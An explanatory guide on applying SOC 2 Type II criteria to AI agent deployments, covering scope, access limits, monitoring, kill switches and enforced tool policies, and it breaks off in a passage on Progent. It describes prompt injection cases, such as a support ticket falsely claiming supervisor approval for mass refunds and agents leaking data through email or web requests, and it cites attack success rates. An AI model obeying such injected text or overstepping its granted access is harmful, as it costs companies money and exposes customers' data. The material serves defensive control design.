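# SOC 2 Type II controls for AI agent deployments: access, monitoring, kill switches and incident response

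## What is a SOC 2 Type II report, and what is an AI agent deployment?

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, an independent accountant tells a company's customers whether the company's controls over their data are sound. A Type II report covers a period of months, and the accountant gives an opinion on both the design of the controls and whether they worked during that period. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can choose and call tools to carry out a task. Companies have begun to deploy agents in systems that SOC 2 reports cover, where the agents read customer records, change settings and pay out money. The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, when no language model could do that work, so applying them to agents takes some interpretation.

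### Who issues a report, and who asks for one

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. An accounting firm independent of the company, called the service auditor, conducts the examination and signs the report.

Customers are usually the ones who request the report. A bank with hundreds of suppliers, for example, could hardly inspect each one itself. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) lists software companies, data centres and managed service providers as the businesses that get this request most often, typically during a sale. Eric Ratcliffe of the audit firm 360 Advanced says on a podcast of the law firm Jackson Lewis that in most of the cases he sees, a contract requires the report, and the customer will not share its data until the vendor has one. The host, Joe Lazzarotti, adds that there is also a legal reason to ask, because guidance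 from the US Department of Labor tells the people responsible for employee benefit plans to assess their vendors' cybersecurity, and a SOC report is one document a vendor can provide.

SOC 2 reports are not public. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, they are for readers who know the system well enough to understand them, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. A company that wants a report it can publish can commission a SOC 3 report, which includes the auditor's opinion but not the details of the tests. SOC 1 is a separate examination of controls that are relevant to customers' financial reporting.

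### Criteria, points of focus and controls

A criterion is an outcome that a company's controls must achieve. Criterion CC6.1, for example, calls for security software and architecture that protect information assets from security events. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are considerations that help in applying it. One point of focus under CC6.1 is that people, infrastructure and software prove their identity before they reach the data. A control is a specific measure the company adopts, such as requiring every program that reads the customer database to sign in with its own credential.

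The company writes its own controls. The AICPA (2022) explained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the criteria do not require any particular set. A company works out its objectives, the threats to them and the size of the resulting risks, then designs controls that reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Two companies with clean reports can therefore protect their data in quite different ways, and a customer can find out how only by reading the list of controls.

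The points of focus do not close that gap, because they are guidance. Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, counts almost 300 of them under 61 criteria, and a company need not show that it meets each one. When the AICPA last revised the document, in 2022, it changed points of focus and left the criteria alone, as EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) sets out. (The AICPA has since proposed changes to the criteria too, the Journal of Accountancy reports.)

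Many criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines those objectives, for a SOC 2 examination, as the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements the system has to satisfy to keep them. Commitments come from contracts, service-level agreements and public statements such as a privacy notice. The auditor therefore has less to measure an agent against if the company has promised nothing about it.

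The criteria fall into five categories. Security is protection against unauthorised access, unauthorised disclosure and damage. Availability means that customers can get at the system and its data as promised, though the category sets no minimum level of performance. Processing integrity asks whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Confidentiality covers any information the company has to keep within a defined circle, trade secrets included, while privacy covers only personal information and how the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and disposes of it. (Practitioners often call the categories "criteria" as well, which causes some confusion.)

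Nine series of common criteria, CC1 to CC9, apply whichever categories a company picks. They make up the entire security category, which is why security is, as Colby says, the only category that every SOC 2 report includes. The other four categories add criteria of their own. CC1 to CC5 follow the COSO framework, a general model of internal control that companies also use for financial reporting.

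| Series | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CC1, control environment | Integrity, board oversight, reporting lines, competent staff and accountability |
| CC2, communication and information | The information that controls depend on, and how it reaches people inside and outside the company |
| CC3, risk assessment | Clear objectives, the risks to them (fraud included) and changes that alter those risks |
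| CC4, monitoring activities | Management's own checks that controls exist and work, and its reporting of deficiencies |
| CC5, control activities | The choice of controls, and the policies and procedures that put them into practice |
| CC6, logical and physical access | Granting, limiting and removing access to systems, data and buildings |
| CC7, system operations | Detecting and dealing with faults and security events |
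| CC8, change management | Making changes in a controlled way and preventing unauthorised ones |
| CC9, risk mitigation | Preparing for business disruption and managing vendors and partners |

### Type I and Type II

A Type I report concerns a single date. The service auditor gives an opinion on the company's description of its system and on whether the controls, if operated as written, would give reasonable assurance (a high level of confidence, short of certainty) that the company keeps its commitments. A Type II report also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period. Unlike a Type I report, it must list the auditor's tests and their results. The AICPA spells the terms "type 1" and "type 2".

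A control might require a manager to review an agent's permissions every quarter. For a Type I report, the auditor can read the procedure and confirm that a manager is assigned the review and has the authority to do it. For a Type II report, the auditor asks for records of the reviews due in the period the report covers and checks whether they took place. Ratcliffe calls Type I a snapshot and says most companies start there.

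### What is in the report

A Type II report has three components. Management writes the system description and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are well designed and effective. The service auditor gives an opinion on the same matters, along with the tests and results that support it.

A SOC 2 report covers the system set out in management's description, which is seldom the whole company. Ratcliffe describes a data centre that rents out space and also manages customers' equipment, but whose report covers only the space. A customer who pays for the management gets little from that report, and neither does a customer whose data passes through an agent that the description omits. Under the AICPA's rules, management may not claim components or controls that do not exist, or include statements that nobody can test, such as advertising puffery. In a Type II report,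 management must also disclose significant changes during the period, which could well include the introduction of an agent. Management need not describe every step of a process or give details that would help an attacker.

A subservice organization is a supplier whose controls the company needs, alongside its own, to keep its commitments. Cloud hosts are a familiar example, and a firm that hosts the language model behind an agent may well be another. Management can handle such a supplier in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the description includes the supplier's relevant controls and the auditor examines them. Under the carve-out method, the auditor does not test the supplier's controls, so a report that carves out the model provider covers no testing at that provider. The description instead names the types of controls the company assumes the supplier has and explains how the company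 monitors the supplier, such as by reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report.

The design of a vendor's system also assumes that customers will operate certain controls, which the AICPA calls "complementary user entity controls". If a customer never removes a former employee's login, that person may still have access to the data even though every control at the vendor worked.

### Opinions and exceptions

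The service auditor can reach four kinds of opinion. An unqualified opinion is a clean one, which Wolf & Company, an accounting firm, explains as a conclusion that the system description is fair, the controls are suitably designed and, in a Type II report, the controls operated effectively. A qualified opinion means that the auditor found material problems, large enough to affect a reader's decisions, in some part of what the report covers. An adverse opinion means that the problems are both material and widespread. In a disclaimer, the auditor expresses no opinion, usually because there is too little evidence. Keiter's *Types of Audit Opinions in SOC 2 Reports* describes disclaimers as extremely rare and mainly a risk for companies that go into an examination unprepared.

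An exception is a case, found in testing, in which a control did not operate as described. Schellman, another audit firm, gives the example of a company that promises to assess its suppliers at least once a year but misses the assessment. Schellman says exceptions are quite common, and Linford & Co's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?* says clean opinions with exceptions listed beneath them are quite common too.

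A report can list an exception and still carry an unqualified opinion because the opinion concerns the commitments, and several controls usually protect each commitment. Suppose the manager skips one quarterly review of the agent's permissions. If a second control sends every permission change to the security team, and the team's records show no changes that quarter, the auditor can reasonably conclude that access stayed under control. *SOC 2 Audit Opinions Explained*, by the compliance software vendor Scytale, gives this kind of backup as the reason an exception need not change the opinion. A qualified opinion would be much more likely if there were no second control or if the manager had skipped every review. Either way, the report lists the missed review among the test results, so a customer who reads only the opinion will not learn of it.

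### The parts of an agent deployment

The model is one of several parts of an agent, and most of the controls that an auditor can test apply to the other parts.

The model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a database or send money. The loop software around it makes action possible, and it works in a cycle:

1. The software sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of the tools it may use.
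2. The model replies with a final answer or with a request to call one of the tools, giving the details (a customer number, say, or an amount).
3. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit that its developers set.

Every action therefore passes through ordinary code before it happens, and anyone who has to control an agent can use that code to block the action.

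In the instructions, often called the system prompt, the company tells the model what its job is and what to avoid. Instructions are a weaker control than limits in code. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "Never refund more than $100", but a $100 limit in the refund tool's code applies no matter what the model writes.

Tools are the functions the agent can call. Some only read data, such as by searching the help pages, and others change something outside the model, such as by issuing a refund or sending an email. Tools need credentials, the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity, and these set the outer limit of what the agent can reach. If a lookup tool's credential opens the whole customer database, a flaw in that tool can expose all of it, even if the agent's task never needs more than one record.

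Memory is the text the software keeps. Within one run, it is the growing record of messages and tool results. Some deployments also store notes that later runs read, so an error or a planted sentence can still affect the agent's work days later. Finally, human approvers are staff who must approve certain calls before the software makes them. They count as a control only if the software waits for their approval.

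### How an agent differs from a service account

Companies have long given programs their own logins, known as service accounts, and the points of focus on access already cover them. A typical example is a nightly billing job that signs in, runs the same queries, writes the invoices and stops. An engineer who reads its code can tell in advance what it will do with its access.

An agent may sign in with the same kind of credential as the billing job, but it chooses its actions at run time, based on the text it receives. Its code shows which tools it could call, but not which ones it will call, in what order or how many times. An agent may some day use a permission that was harmless in the billing job because the job never used it.

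An agent given the same ticket twice can also produce different wording and sometimes different tool calls, partly because models commonly choose each word with some randomness. A billing job that handled a case correctly last week will handle the identical case correctly today if nobody has changed the code or the data. A single correct result from an agent is only weak evidence of how often it gets such cases right.

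The third difference is that text an agent reads can redirect it, whereas the billing job normally treats what it reads only as data. A model receives the company's instructions and the customer's message as one stretch of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in material the agent will read, such as a support ticket, an attached file or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the company. For example, a customer could write, under an ordinary complaint, that a supervisor has approved refunds on all of last year's invoices and that the agent should issue them now. If the agent complies, no password has been stolen, and the access log shows a valid credential calling a tool it had permission to call.

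### The support agent: an invented example

The following deployment and its figures are invented. A software company has put an agent on its customer support queue. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the customer's account and payments, searches the help pages, writes a reply, and issues a refund if it judges that one is due.

The agent handles 2,000 tickets a day with about 6 tool calls each, or roughly 12,000 tool calls a day. The model costs $0.40 per ticket, which is $800 a day. About 300 tickets a day, around 15%, end in a refund. The refund tool's code caps each refund at $100 but does not limit how many refunds the agent can issue.

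On a normal day, the agent issues about 300 refunds, so the $100 cap on each one keeps the total to about $30,000 or less. The cap doesn't limit the number of refunds. If a fault or an injected instruction led the agent to refund $100 on every ticket, the day's refunds would total $200,000, and the total could be higher because the agent can call the tool more than once on the same ticket. The cap would still have worked as designed, so an auditor who tested it on any refund from that day would find an amount of $100 or less and record no exception.

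## Which SOC 2 criteria apply to an agent, and what do they say about AI?

The current SOC 2 criteria do not mention AI agents, but they apply to agents because each criterion states an outcome for the company's system without specifying the technology. For example, the access criteria cover a program that reads customer records whether a fixed script or a language model picks the record.

Digital Applied, a vendor of AI services, says the AICPA wrote the criteria when software changed about once a quarter, data pipelines were deterministic, and access control meant deciding which user could open which resource. None of these assumptions holds cleanly for an agent. The vendor still favors mapping the existing criteria to agents over inventing a new framework, arguing that only the implementation and the evidence have to change. That is right for most of the criteria, though a few fit an agent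 poorly.

### The criteria and the agent controls that go with them

The criteria contain no controls for agents, so the right-hand column below is interpretation. Each of the last four rows applies only if the company's report includes that row's category (availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy).

| Criterion | Outcome in the AICPA's text, shortened | Practitioners' reading for an agent |
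|---|---|---|
| CC3.1 to CC3.4 | Clear objectives; analysis of the risks to them, including fraud and significant changes | A written risk assessment of the agent, repeated when the company adds a tool or raises a limit |
| CC6.1 | Security software and architecture that protect information assets | An identity of the agent's own, and tools that reach only the data the task needs |
| CC6.2 | Registration and authorisation of users before they get credentials; removal when access ends | A named owner who approves the agent's credential and has it withdrawn |
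| CC6.3 | Access that follows roles or system design, with regard to least privilege (no more access than the task needs) and separation of duties | Separate permissions for looking up a payment and for refunding it; human approval of risky calls |
| CC6.6 | Protection against threats from outside the system's boundaries | Checks on tickets, attachments and web pages that the agent reads |
| CC6.7 | Limits on who and what may send, move or remove information, and protection on the way | Limits on what the agent may send to the model provider, to email addresses and to websites |
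| CC6.8 | Prevention or detection of unauthorised or malicious software | A list of approved tools, and an isolated environment for any code the agent runs |
| CC7.1 | Detection of configuration changes that create vulnerabilities, and of exposure to newly discovered ones | Alerts when someone alters the agent's tools or permissions outside the normal process |
| CC7.2 | Monitoring for anomalies that point to attacks, disasters or errors, and analysis of those anomalies | A trace (the ordered record of a run) for every ticket, with alerts on unusual tool calls |
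| CC7.3 | Evaluation of security events to decide whether they are incidents | A rule for when odd behaviour by the agent counts as an incident |
| CC7.4 | A defined programme to understand, contain, remedy and communicate incidents | A runbook (written steps for staff) and a kill switch that stops the agent from outside |
| CC7.5 | Recovery from incidents | Correction of wrong refunds and replies, and conditions for restarting the agent |
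| CC8.1 | Authorisation, testing and approval of changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | The same process for prompts, model versions and tool definitions as for code |
| CC9.2 | Assessment and management of risks from vendors and business partners | A review of the model provider and of outside suppliers of tools |
| A1.1 to A1.3 | Management of capacity; backup and recovery arrangements; tests of recovery plans | A plan for the model provider's rate limits and outages, such as passing the queue to staff |
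| PI1.1 to PI1.5 | Clear specifications; complete, accurate and timely inputs, processing, outputs and storage | A written definition of a correct refund, and checks of actual refunds against it |
| C1.1 and C1.2 | Identification and protection of confidential information, and its disposal | Deletion dates for prompts, traces and stored memory |
| P1 to P8 | Notice, consent, collection, use, access, disclosure, quality and enforcement for personal information | A notice that an agent reads tickets, and limits on what the model provider may do with them |

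There is a practical reason to start with the access rows. In the highlights of its 13th annual SOC reporting conference, EY reports that logical access accounted for 40% of the SOC 2 deviations in a survey of over 2,000 SOC reports that supported customers' 2024 and 2025 financial audits. The survey did not single out agents, and reports that support financial audits may not be typical of all SOC 2 reports. Still, speakers at the conference advised companies to reduce their shared and service accounts, and each new agent usually adds such an account.

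Vendors of compliance software also publish mappings, and some don't match the text of the criteria. Roval AI, which sells tools for governing agents, claims that its audit trail satisfies CC7.1, but that criterion covers configuration changes and vulnerabilities. A log of an agent's actions fits better under CC7.2. The company also claims that its proxy, a gateway between the agent and the model, satisfies C1.2. That criterion covers the disposal of confidential information, which a gateway that inspects traffic does not do.

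Roval AI also claims that checking for drift every 15 minutes satisfies CC8.1. Under CC8.1, a company authorises, tests and approves a change before putting it into service. A check that runs afterwards can only reveal that someone skipped those steps, and the support agent, at 12,000 tool calls a day, could make about 125 calls between checks. The check is worth having as a second control, but if the company lists it as the only one, the auditor will find no approval under CC8.1.

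### Where the wording fits an agent badly

CC6.2 concerns "users", and its text reads most naturally as a rule about people joining and leaving a company, though practitioners treat an agent as another user. A point of focus under CC6.1 fits agents more clearly because it covers credentials for infrastructure and software. The company registers and authorises a program before giving it a credential, and removes the credential when the program no longer needs it. This point of focus has long applied to ordinary software such as a billing job, so it doesn't address how an agent chooses to use its access.

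Prompt injection is harder to match to a criterion. CC6.8 concerns malicious software, but a sentence in a support ticket is not software. An injected instruction is a threat from outside the system, which CC6.6 does address, but companies usually meet that criterion with firewalls and stronger sign-in rules. A ticket containing an injected instruction gets past both because customers are allowed to send tickets. An auditor could test every firewall rule and find no exceptions even if a customer's message had taken control of the agent.

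No criterion requires a kill switch either. The closest, CC7.4, requires the company to be able to contain an incident, which it can do by revoking a credential or taking the whole support system offline. CC7.4 also sets no time limit, so a company that needs an afternoon to stop its agent can meet it if the company's commitments allow that long. An agent handling 2,000 tickets a day would process several hundred in that time.

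No SOC 2 criterion specifically covers model spending, but two can apply indirectly. The support agent's $800 a day is the company's own money, and a bill ten times as high would not directly harm customers. However, a jump in cost may be the first sign of a loop or an attack, which makes it an anomaly under CC7.2. Spending also becomes a capacity problem under A1.1 if the agent uses up its allowance with the provider and stops answering tickets.

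The refunds raise the same difficulty with larger sums, because the criteria measure controls against the company's objectives, which are mainly its commitments to customers. On the day the agent pays $100 on every ticket, the company loses $200,000 to its customers. Unless the company has promised accurate billing or refunds, it is not clear which commitment it has broken. CC3.3, on fraud, gives management a reason to consider the risk beforehand, but it too refers to risks to objectives.

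Customer data is a clearer case. If an injected instruction makes the agent copy another customer's record into a reply, that breaks a commitment almost every software company makes, and CC6.1, CC6.3 and CC6.7 are all relevant to it. The attack and the weakness in the agent may be the same as in the first case, but the report's reader has far more protection against this outcome.

Processing integrity would cover the refunds directly, but it is optional, and a report on security alone need not test whether the agent's decisions are right. Under PI1.1, a company that includes the category must first specify what the processing is supposed to do. The specification for a billing job is a formula, but for the support agent somebody must write down when a refund is due, clearly enough that two reviewers looking at the same ticket would mostly agree. Without that written standard, reviewers cannot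 check whether the agent's 300 daily refunds are correct.

### Which agents the report covers

The mapping applies only to agents inside the system that management describes. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast on AI and the changing criteria, lists the places where a company may use AI: service delivery, the operation of controls, development, monitoring and the work of its suppliers. The report covers an agent differently depending on where it is used.

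The support agent delivers a service by reading customers' data and acting on their accounts, so it is part of the system's software, and the controls over it belong in the report alongside those over the ticket database. This is even clearer for an agent that the company sells as its product, because the commitments in the contract are about the agent itself. If customers connect their own tools to that agent and choose which calls need approval, the vendor should list those choices in its description among the controls it assumes customers operate. A customer who gives the agent an administrator's credential can't then expect the vendor's report to cover the result.

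An agent for internal use may fall outside the scope of the SOC 2 report. Scope depends on what the agent's credentials can reach, and the department that bought it is a poor guide to that. An agent that drafts job adverts and has no access to customer data has little bearing on the company's service commitments. The same agent enters the scope once somebody lets it search the shared drive where the support team keeps exported tickets.

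A coding agent with production access can change the system that all the other controls protect, but it is easy to overlook because it serves no customer and appears in no contract. If it only proposes changes and an engineer reviews each one before release, the review is the control, and CC8.1 covers the agent's work much as it covers a junior programmer's. If the agent can release code or alter the live database itself, its credential is among the most powerful in the company, and CC6.3 applies fully.

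Agents that operate controls are a separate case. A company might let an agent approve routine access requests or decide which security alerts need a person. To judge whether such a control worked throughout the audit period, the auditor needs a record of the agent's decisions and some check on whether they were correct. Reading the procedure is not enough, because the agent may treat two similar requests differently.

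The last item on KPMG's list is suppliers. Deciding whether a supplier is a subservice organization takes judgement, and KSM, an accounting firm, calls the wording of the test "very subjective". For example, if the company has promised customers that nobody keeps their ticket text for more than 30 days, the firm that hosts the support agent's model is a subservice organization, because only the host can delete its own copies and the company can't keep its promise without the host's controls. If the company removes everything confidential before sending the text, it might reasonably treat the host as an ordinary vendor under CC9.2, and the system description needs much less detail about the host.

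Management draws these boundaries. The AICPA's 2018 description criteria require it to describe the system's infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data, but do not explicitly require it to list agents. If the description mentions only "support tooling", the auditor, who tests the controls it sets out, might never ask for the support agent's permissions or traces. The auditor also gives an opinion on whether the description is fair, and an omission that would mislead readers counts against it, but this helps only if the auditor finds out that the agent exists. If the description includes the agent, management also has to disclose incidents involving it that arose from ineffective controls or seriously harmed management's commitments.

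### The 2022 revision

The AICPA last revised the official text in 2022, before companies had agents to describe. The revision left the criteria unchanged, but EY notes that it might still require companies to change their controls and disclosures. Accounting firms differed over how binding the new points of focus were. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* presents them as "new control requirements", while AAFCPAs (2023) and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* treat them as guidance, as the AICPA does.

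The two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. AAFCPAs also tells companies to incorporate the revised points into their controls and next report, and a company that skips one should expect the auditor to ask why.

Some of the 2022 points suit agents well, although they weren't written for them. Wolf & Company lists accurate diagrams of networks and data flows, which for the support system must show ticket text going to the model provider. The firm also lists separation of duties in the change process, so that nobody approves or tests their own work. A coding agent that writes a change, writes the tests for it and then approves the release fails this under any interpretation. It is less certain whether one copy of a model can approve what another copy wrote, because the two are separate runs but are likely to share the same blind spots.

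Other points of focus do not cover agents. A company could complete the hardware inventory that Wolf & Company describes without recording a single agent. Baker Tilly explains that some of the common criteria carry additional points of focus for companies that choose the privacy category. These could well affect the support agent, since most tickets contain somebody's name and address.

In August 2026, the security consultancy Tevora (2026) confirmed that the 2017 criteria and the 2018 description criteria, both with their 2022 guidance, were still the published versions. It advised companies against making major changes based on speculation.

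### The drafts of 2026

In October 2026 the AICPA published an exposure draft of its proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria for public comment. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the new points of focus on AI. Two cover attacks by prompt manipulation and data poisoning. The rest cover how a company governs its AI, monitors its models, manages training data, tells people when an AI produced an output, and handles the risks of automated decisions.

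Prompt manipulation is the most useful addition to the guidance for an agent, because CC6.6 and CC6.8 do not clearly cover prompt injection. It would give an auditor a reason to ask what the company does about hostile text in tickets, even if the firewall tests find no problems. Data poisoning is a related attack in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. The term traditionally refers to training data, but the support agent's stored notes and the help pages it searches could also be exposed. The point on automated decisions applies to refunds that no human approves, and the one on training data applies to any use of customers' tickets to train a later model.

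Umesh's account includes no point of focus specifically on agents, on service accounts or on shutting a system down. The points on model monitoring and automated decision-making are related, but a company could monitor its model closely and still have no quick way to stop it. On the available evidence, companies and auditors would still read a kill switch into incident containment under the new criteria, as they do under the old.

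The AI topics are also points of focus, so a company would not have to address each one with a control if the AICPA keeps the present status of such points. But the draft also changes the criteria themselves. According to Umesh, it merges overlapping concepts, drops unneeded criteria, adds requirements where more attention is needed and makes the wording consistent. In a preview written before the changes came out, KPMG expected criteria designed only for SOC 2 and SOC 3 examinations. Anyone who builds an agent programme around the present criteria numbers, such as CC6.1, should therefore plan to redo the mapping.

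O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group is taking comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027. Umesh adds that, if the AICPA approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier. An engagement that starts in November 2027 could therefore still use the 2017 criteria, and customers might rely on its report well into 2028. Until then, two vendors with similar agents may hold reports under different criteria, so a customer comparing them will have to check which version each report used.

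A second proposal followed in November, this one on the description criteria (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It may be as important for agents as the first, because the description determines what the auditor tests. If a company's description never mentions its agent, a point of focus on prompt manipulation does little for that company's customers.

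### What audit firms add in the meantime

Companies can already go beyond the criteria with a SOC 2+ report, in which, according to KSM, the auditor presents controls from another framework alongside the SOC 2 controls. A company could add the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, and have its AI controls examined before the new criteria take effect. But adding a framework is voluntary, and a company with weak controls over its agent has little reason to add one.

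KPMG addresses AI within the ordinary SOC 2 report. Its webcast lists AI-related risks to monitor: data quality, model reliability, bias, explainability, security, confidentiality and privacy. It also lists the auditing team's competence in AI as a consideration. Security, confidentiality and privacy are SOC 2 categories. Bias and explainability are not, and they affect a SOC 2 opinion mainly when the company has made a commitment about them. For example, if the software company has promised to give customers a reason whenever it refuses a refund, the auditor can test whether the agent gives one. Without such a promise, an unexplained refusal breaks no criterion.

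Writing about the vulnerabilities that AI now helps people find, EY warns that auditors have less patience with general descriptions of controls, and that a statement such as "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer be enough. EY was not discussing agents, but the warning applies to them too. "The company monitors its AI agent" would give an auditor almost nothing to test. An auditor can test a control that names the measure, the limit, and the person who receives the alert, because its failure can leave a record.

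These approaches differ in what they give a customer. A SOC 2+ report can extend the opinion to the added framework, whereas KPMG's considerations and EY's demand for detail affect how the auditor plans and tests an ordinary examination, and a reader may see no sign of them except in the wording of the controls. (The AICPA is also developing a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports; the Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.)

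## How is an agent's access limited to what its task needs?

A company limits an agent's access by restricting its credentials, tools and network connections, and by requiring a person's approval for certain steps. A rule in the prompt is much weaker, because a sentence in a customer's ticket can lead the model to ignore it. If the agent's credential doesn't permit deleting accounts, the account system rejects the request regardless of what the model has read.

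Models vary widely in how well they resist hostile text. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models against 500 attacks each, with no enforced limits. On average, the attacks got agents to misuse their privileges in 90.55% of cases when the agents decided one step at a time, and in 79.05% when they first wrote a plan. The more capable models tended to do worse. Recent commercial models have done far better in other tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

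The two tests used different attacks, so their figures aren't comparable. But even at a success rate of 0.09%, an attacker could eventually succeed by sending the support agent enough tickets. Permissions are also easier to audit. An auditor can read them in a configuration file and ask an engineer to try a forbidden call, whereas the record of a model's good behaviour covers only the cases that happened to come up.

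### A separate identity and a named owner

The support agent needs a credential that nothing else uses. If it shared the nightly billing job's login, the payment system's log wouldn't show which program made a refund, and the company couldn't revoke the agent's access without also stopping the invoices.

The security non-profit OWASP (2025) lists "Identity and Privilege Abuse" third among the ten main risks for agentic applications. According to a summary by the security vendor Aikido, agents often inherit powerful credentials from users or systems, then reuse them for other purposes or pass them to other agents. The remedies it lists include an isolated identity for each agent and an authorisation check on every action.

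Each identity also needs a named person who approves its access and has it withdrawn when the need ends. In the example, that is the head of support. Ownership tends to lapse when people change jobs. The normal leaving process removes a departing employee's own login, but the credentials of any agents they own stay active. The leaving checklist should list those agents and name who will take them over.

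### Whose authority the agent uses

The support agent works through the queue on its own authority, using its own credential, and no member of staff signs in for it. An internal assistant that searches an employee's calendar normally acts on the employee's behalf and should reach only what that employee can already open.

An agent with wider rights than the person directing it can give that person access they shouldn't have. Suppose the internal assistant's credential opens every folder on the shared drive, and a junior employee asks it for the salary list. The drive receives a valid credential and returns the file. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for somebody who lacks them. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, another vendor's summary, describes the same abuse by an attacker. To prevent it, the software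 checks each request against both the agent's and the user's permissions, and allows only what both permit.

The support agent could make the same mistake with customers. A customer who signs in to the website sees one account, but the agent can look up any of them. If the model chose the customer number, a ticket that quoted somebody else's number might bring back that person's record. The loop software therefore takes the number from the signed-in session in which the customer opened the ticket, and the model has no way to change it. (Tickets that arrive by email need another check, since anyone can forge a sender's address.)

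For agents that act on a user's behalf, much of the machinery already exists. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. In its authorisation specification of 28 July 2026, the server that grants access must implement OAuth 2.1, a standard way to give a program limited access without giving it a password. In the usual sequence:

1. The agent's software sends the user to the authorisation server.
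2. The user signs in there and consents to a list of permissions.
3. The authorisation server issues a token that carries those permissions and expires after a set time.
4. The agent's software presents the token with each request to a tool.

Access gets harder to follow as more parties are involved. A deployment may include a user, a host application and several clients, and the links between them can cross organisational boundaries (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). If a tool server passed the user's token to another service, that service would gain the user's rights without the user's consent.

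The specification recommends that agent software identify itself through a metadata document, but also permits it to register automatically with the authorisation server. Automatic registration fits poorly with the point of focus under CC6.1 that has the company register and authorise software before issuing a credential. A company that allows automatic registration should add its own approval step.

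Using MCP does not by itself show that a tool's access is controlled. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), made authorisation optional and advised tool servers that run as local programs not to use its authorisation flow. Even if all of a company's tools use MCP, an auditor still has to ask which of them check a token.

### Credentials that expire

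Akto's summary of the OWASP list recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials, with each session limited to a particular resource. In the example, the support agent's software requests a new token for each ticket, and the token expires after 15 minutes. A token that leaks into a log or a reply will have expired before most people could find it.

Expiry mainly protects against credentials that people create for one job and then forget. It also limits how long a withdrawn agent could keep working, although in an emergency the company will want to revoke the token at once. It doesn't prevent misuse in the 15 minutes before the token expires, when an agent following an injected instruction can use the token as freely as one following a legitimate instruction.

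### Tools, arguments and destinations

The simplest way to limit an agent is to list the tools it may call and block everything else. The list is more useful when the tools are narrow. For example, a tool that refunds one payment is easier to control than one that sends any command to the payment system, even if both use the same connection.

Many harmful calls use a permitted tool with the wrong details, so the company also has to limit the tool's arguments, the values the model fills in when calling it. For a refund, these are the payment and the amount. Code checks the values before the tool runs, and a call that fails never reaches the payment system.

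Outbound connections need the same care because an agent can leak data through a channel it is allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how an injected instruction can make an agent with permission to send email put sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. For the support agent, the remedy is to allow replies only to the customer who opened the ticket. Web access is a less obvious channel. An attacker can get an agent to open a web address containing customer data, which the attacker's server records when the request arrives. In *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), undefended agents told to fetch an attacker's address with a read-only tool did so in 85 of 168 attempts.

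The support agent's complete policy is short. The software enforces every limit in it, and the head of support approves any change.

| Tool | What the agent may do | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Read the ticket assigned to the current run | None |
| Look up account | Read the account of the customer who opened the ticket | None |
| Look up payments | Read that customer's payments, without card numbers | None |
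| Search help pages | Search the company's published help pages | None |
| Send reply | Reply to the customer who opened the ticket | None |
| Issue refund | Refund a payment by that customer, up to $100 per refund | None up to $100; staff handle larger refunds under their own logins |
| Any other tool or web address | Nothing | The head of support must first change the policy |

Each row limits a single call, so the policy still doesn't limit the number of refunds. That would need a running total, which no single call contains. Akto's summary recommends monitoring for problems like this, where each call looks legitimate but the sequence has an unauthorised result.

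### Tests of enforced tool policies

Researchers have built systems that enforce policies like this one and measured how many attacks they stop and how many legitimate tasks they disrupt. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), one of the best known, places a checker between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments, such as a fixed value or a text pattern. If a call matches no rule, the checker blocks it and returns an error so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

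Progent can also use a language model to write the policy. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, the model first writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. When the list turns out to require a Slack message, the model proposes adding the Slack tool. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, compares the old and new policies. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it allows less and asks for approval if it allows more. An injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger would need a new permission, so it can't take effect unless the approver agrees.

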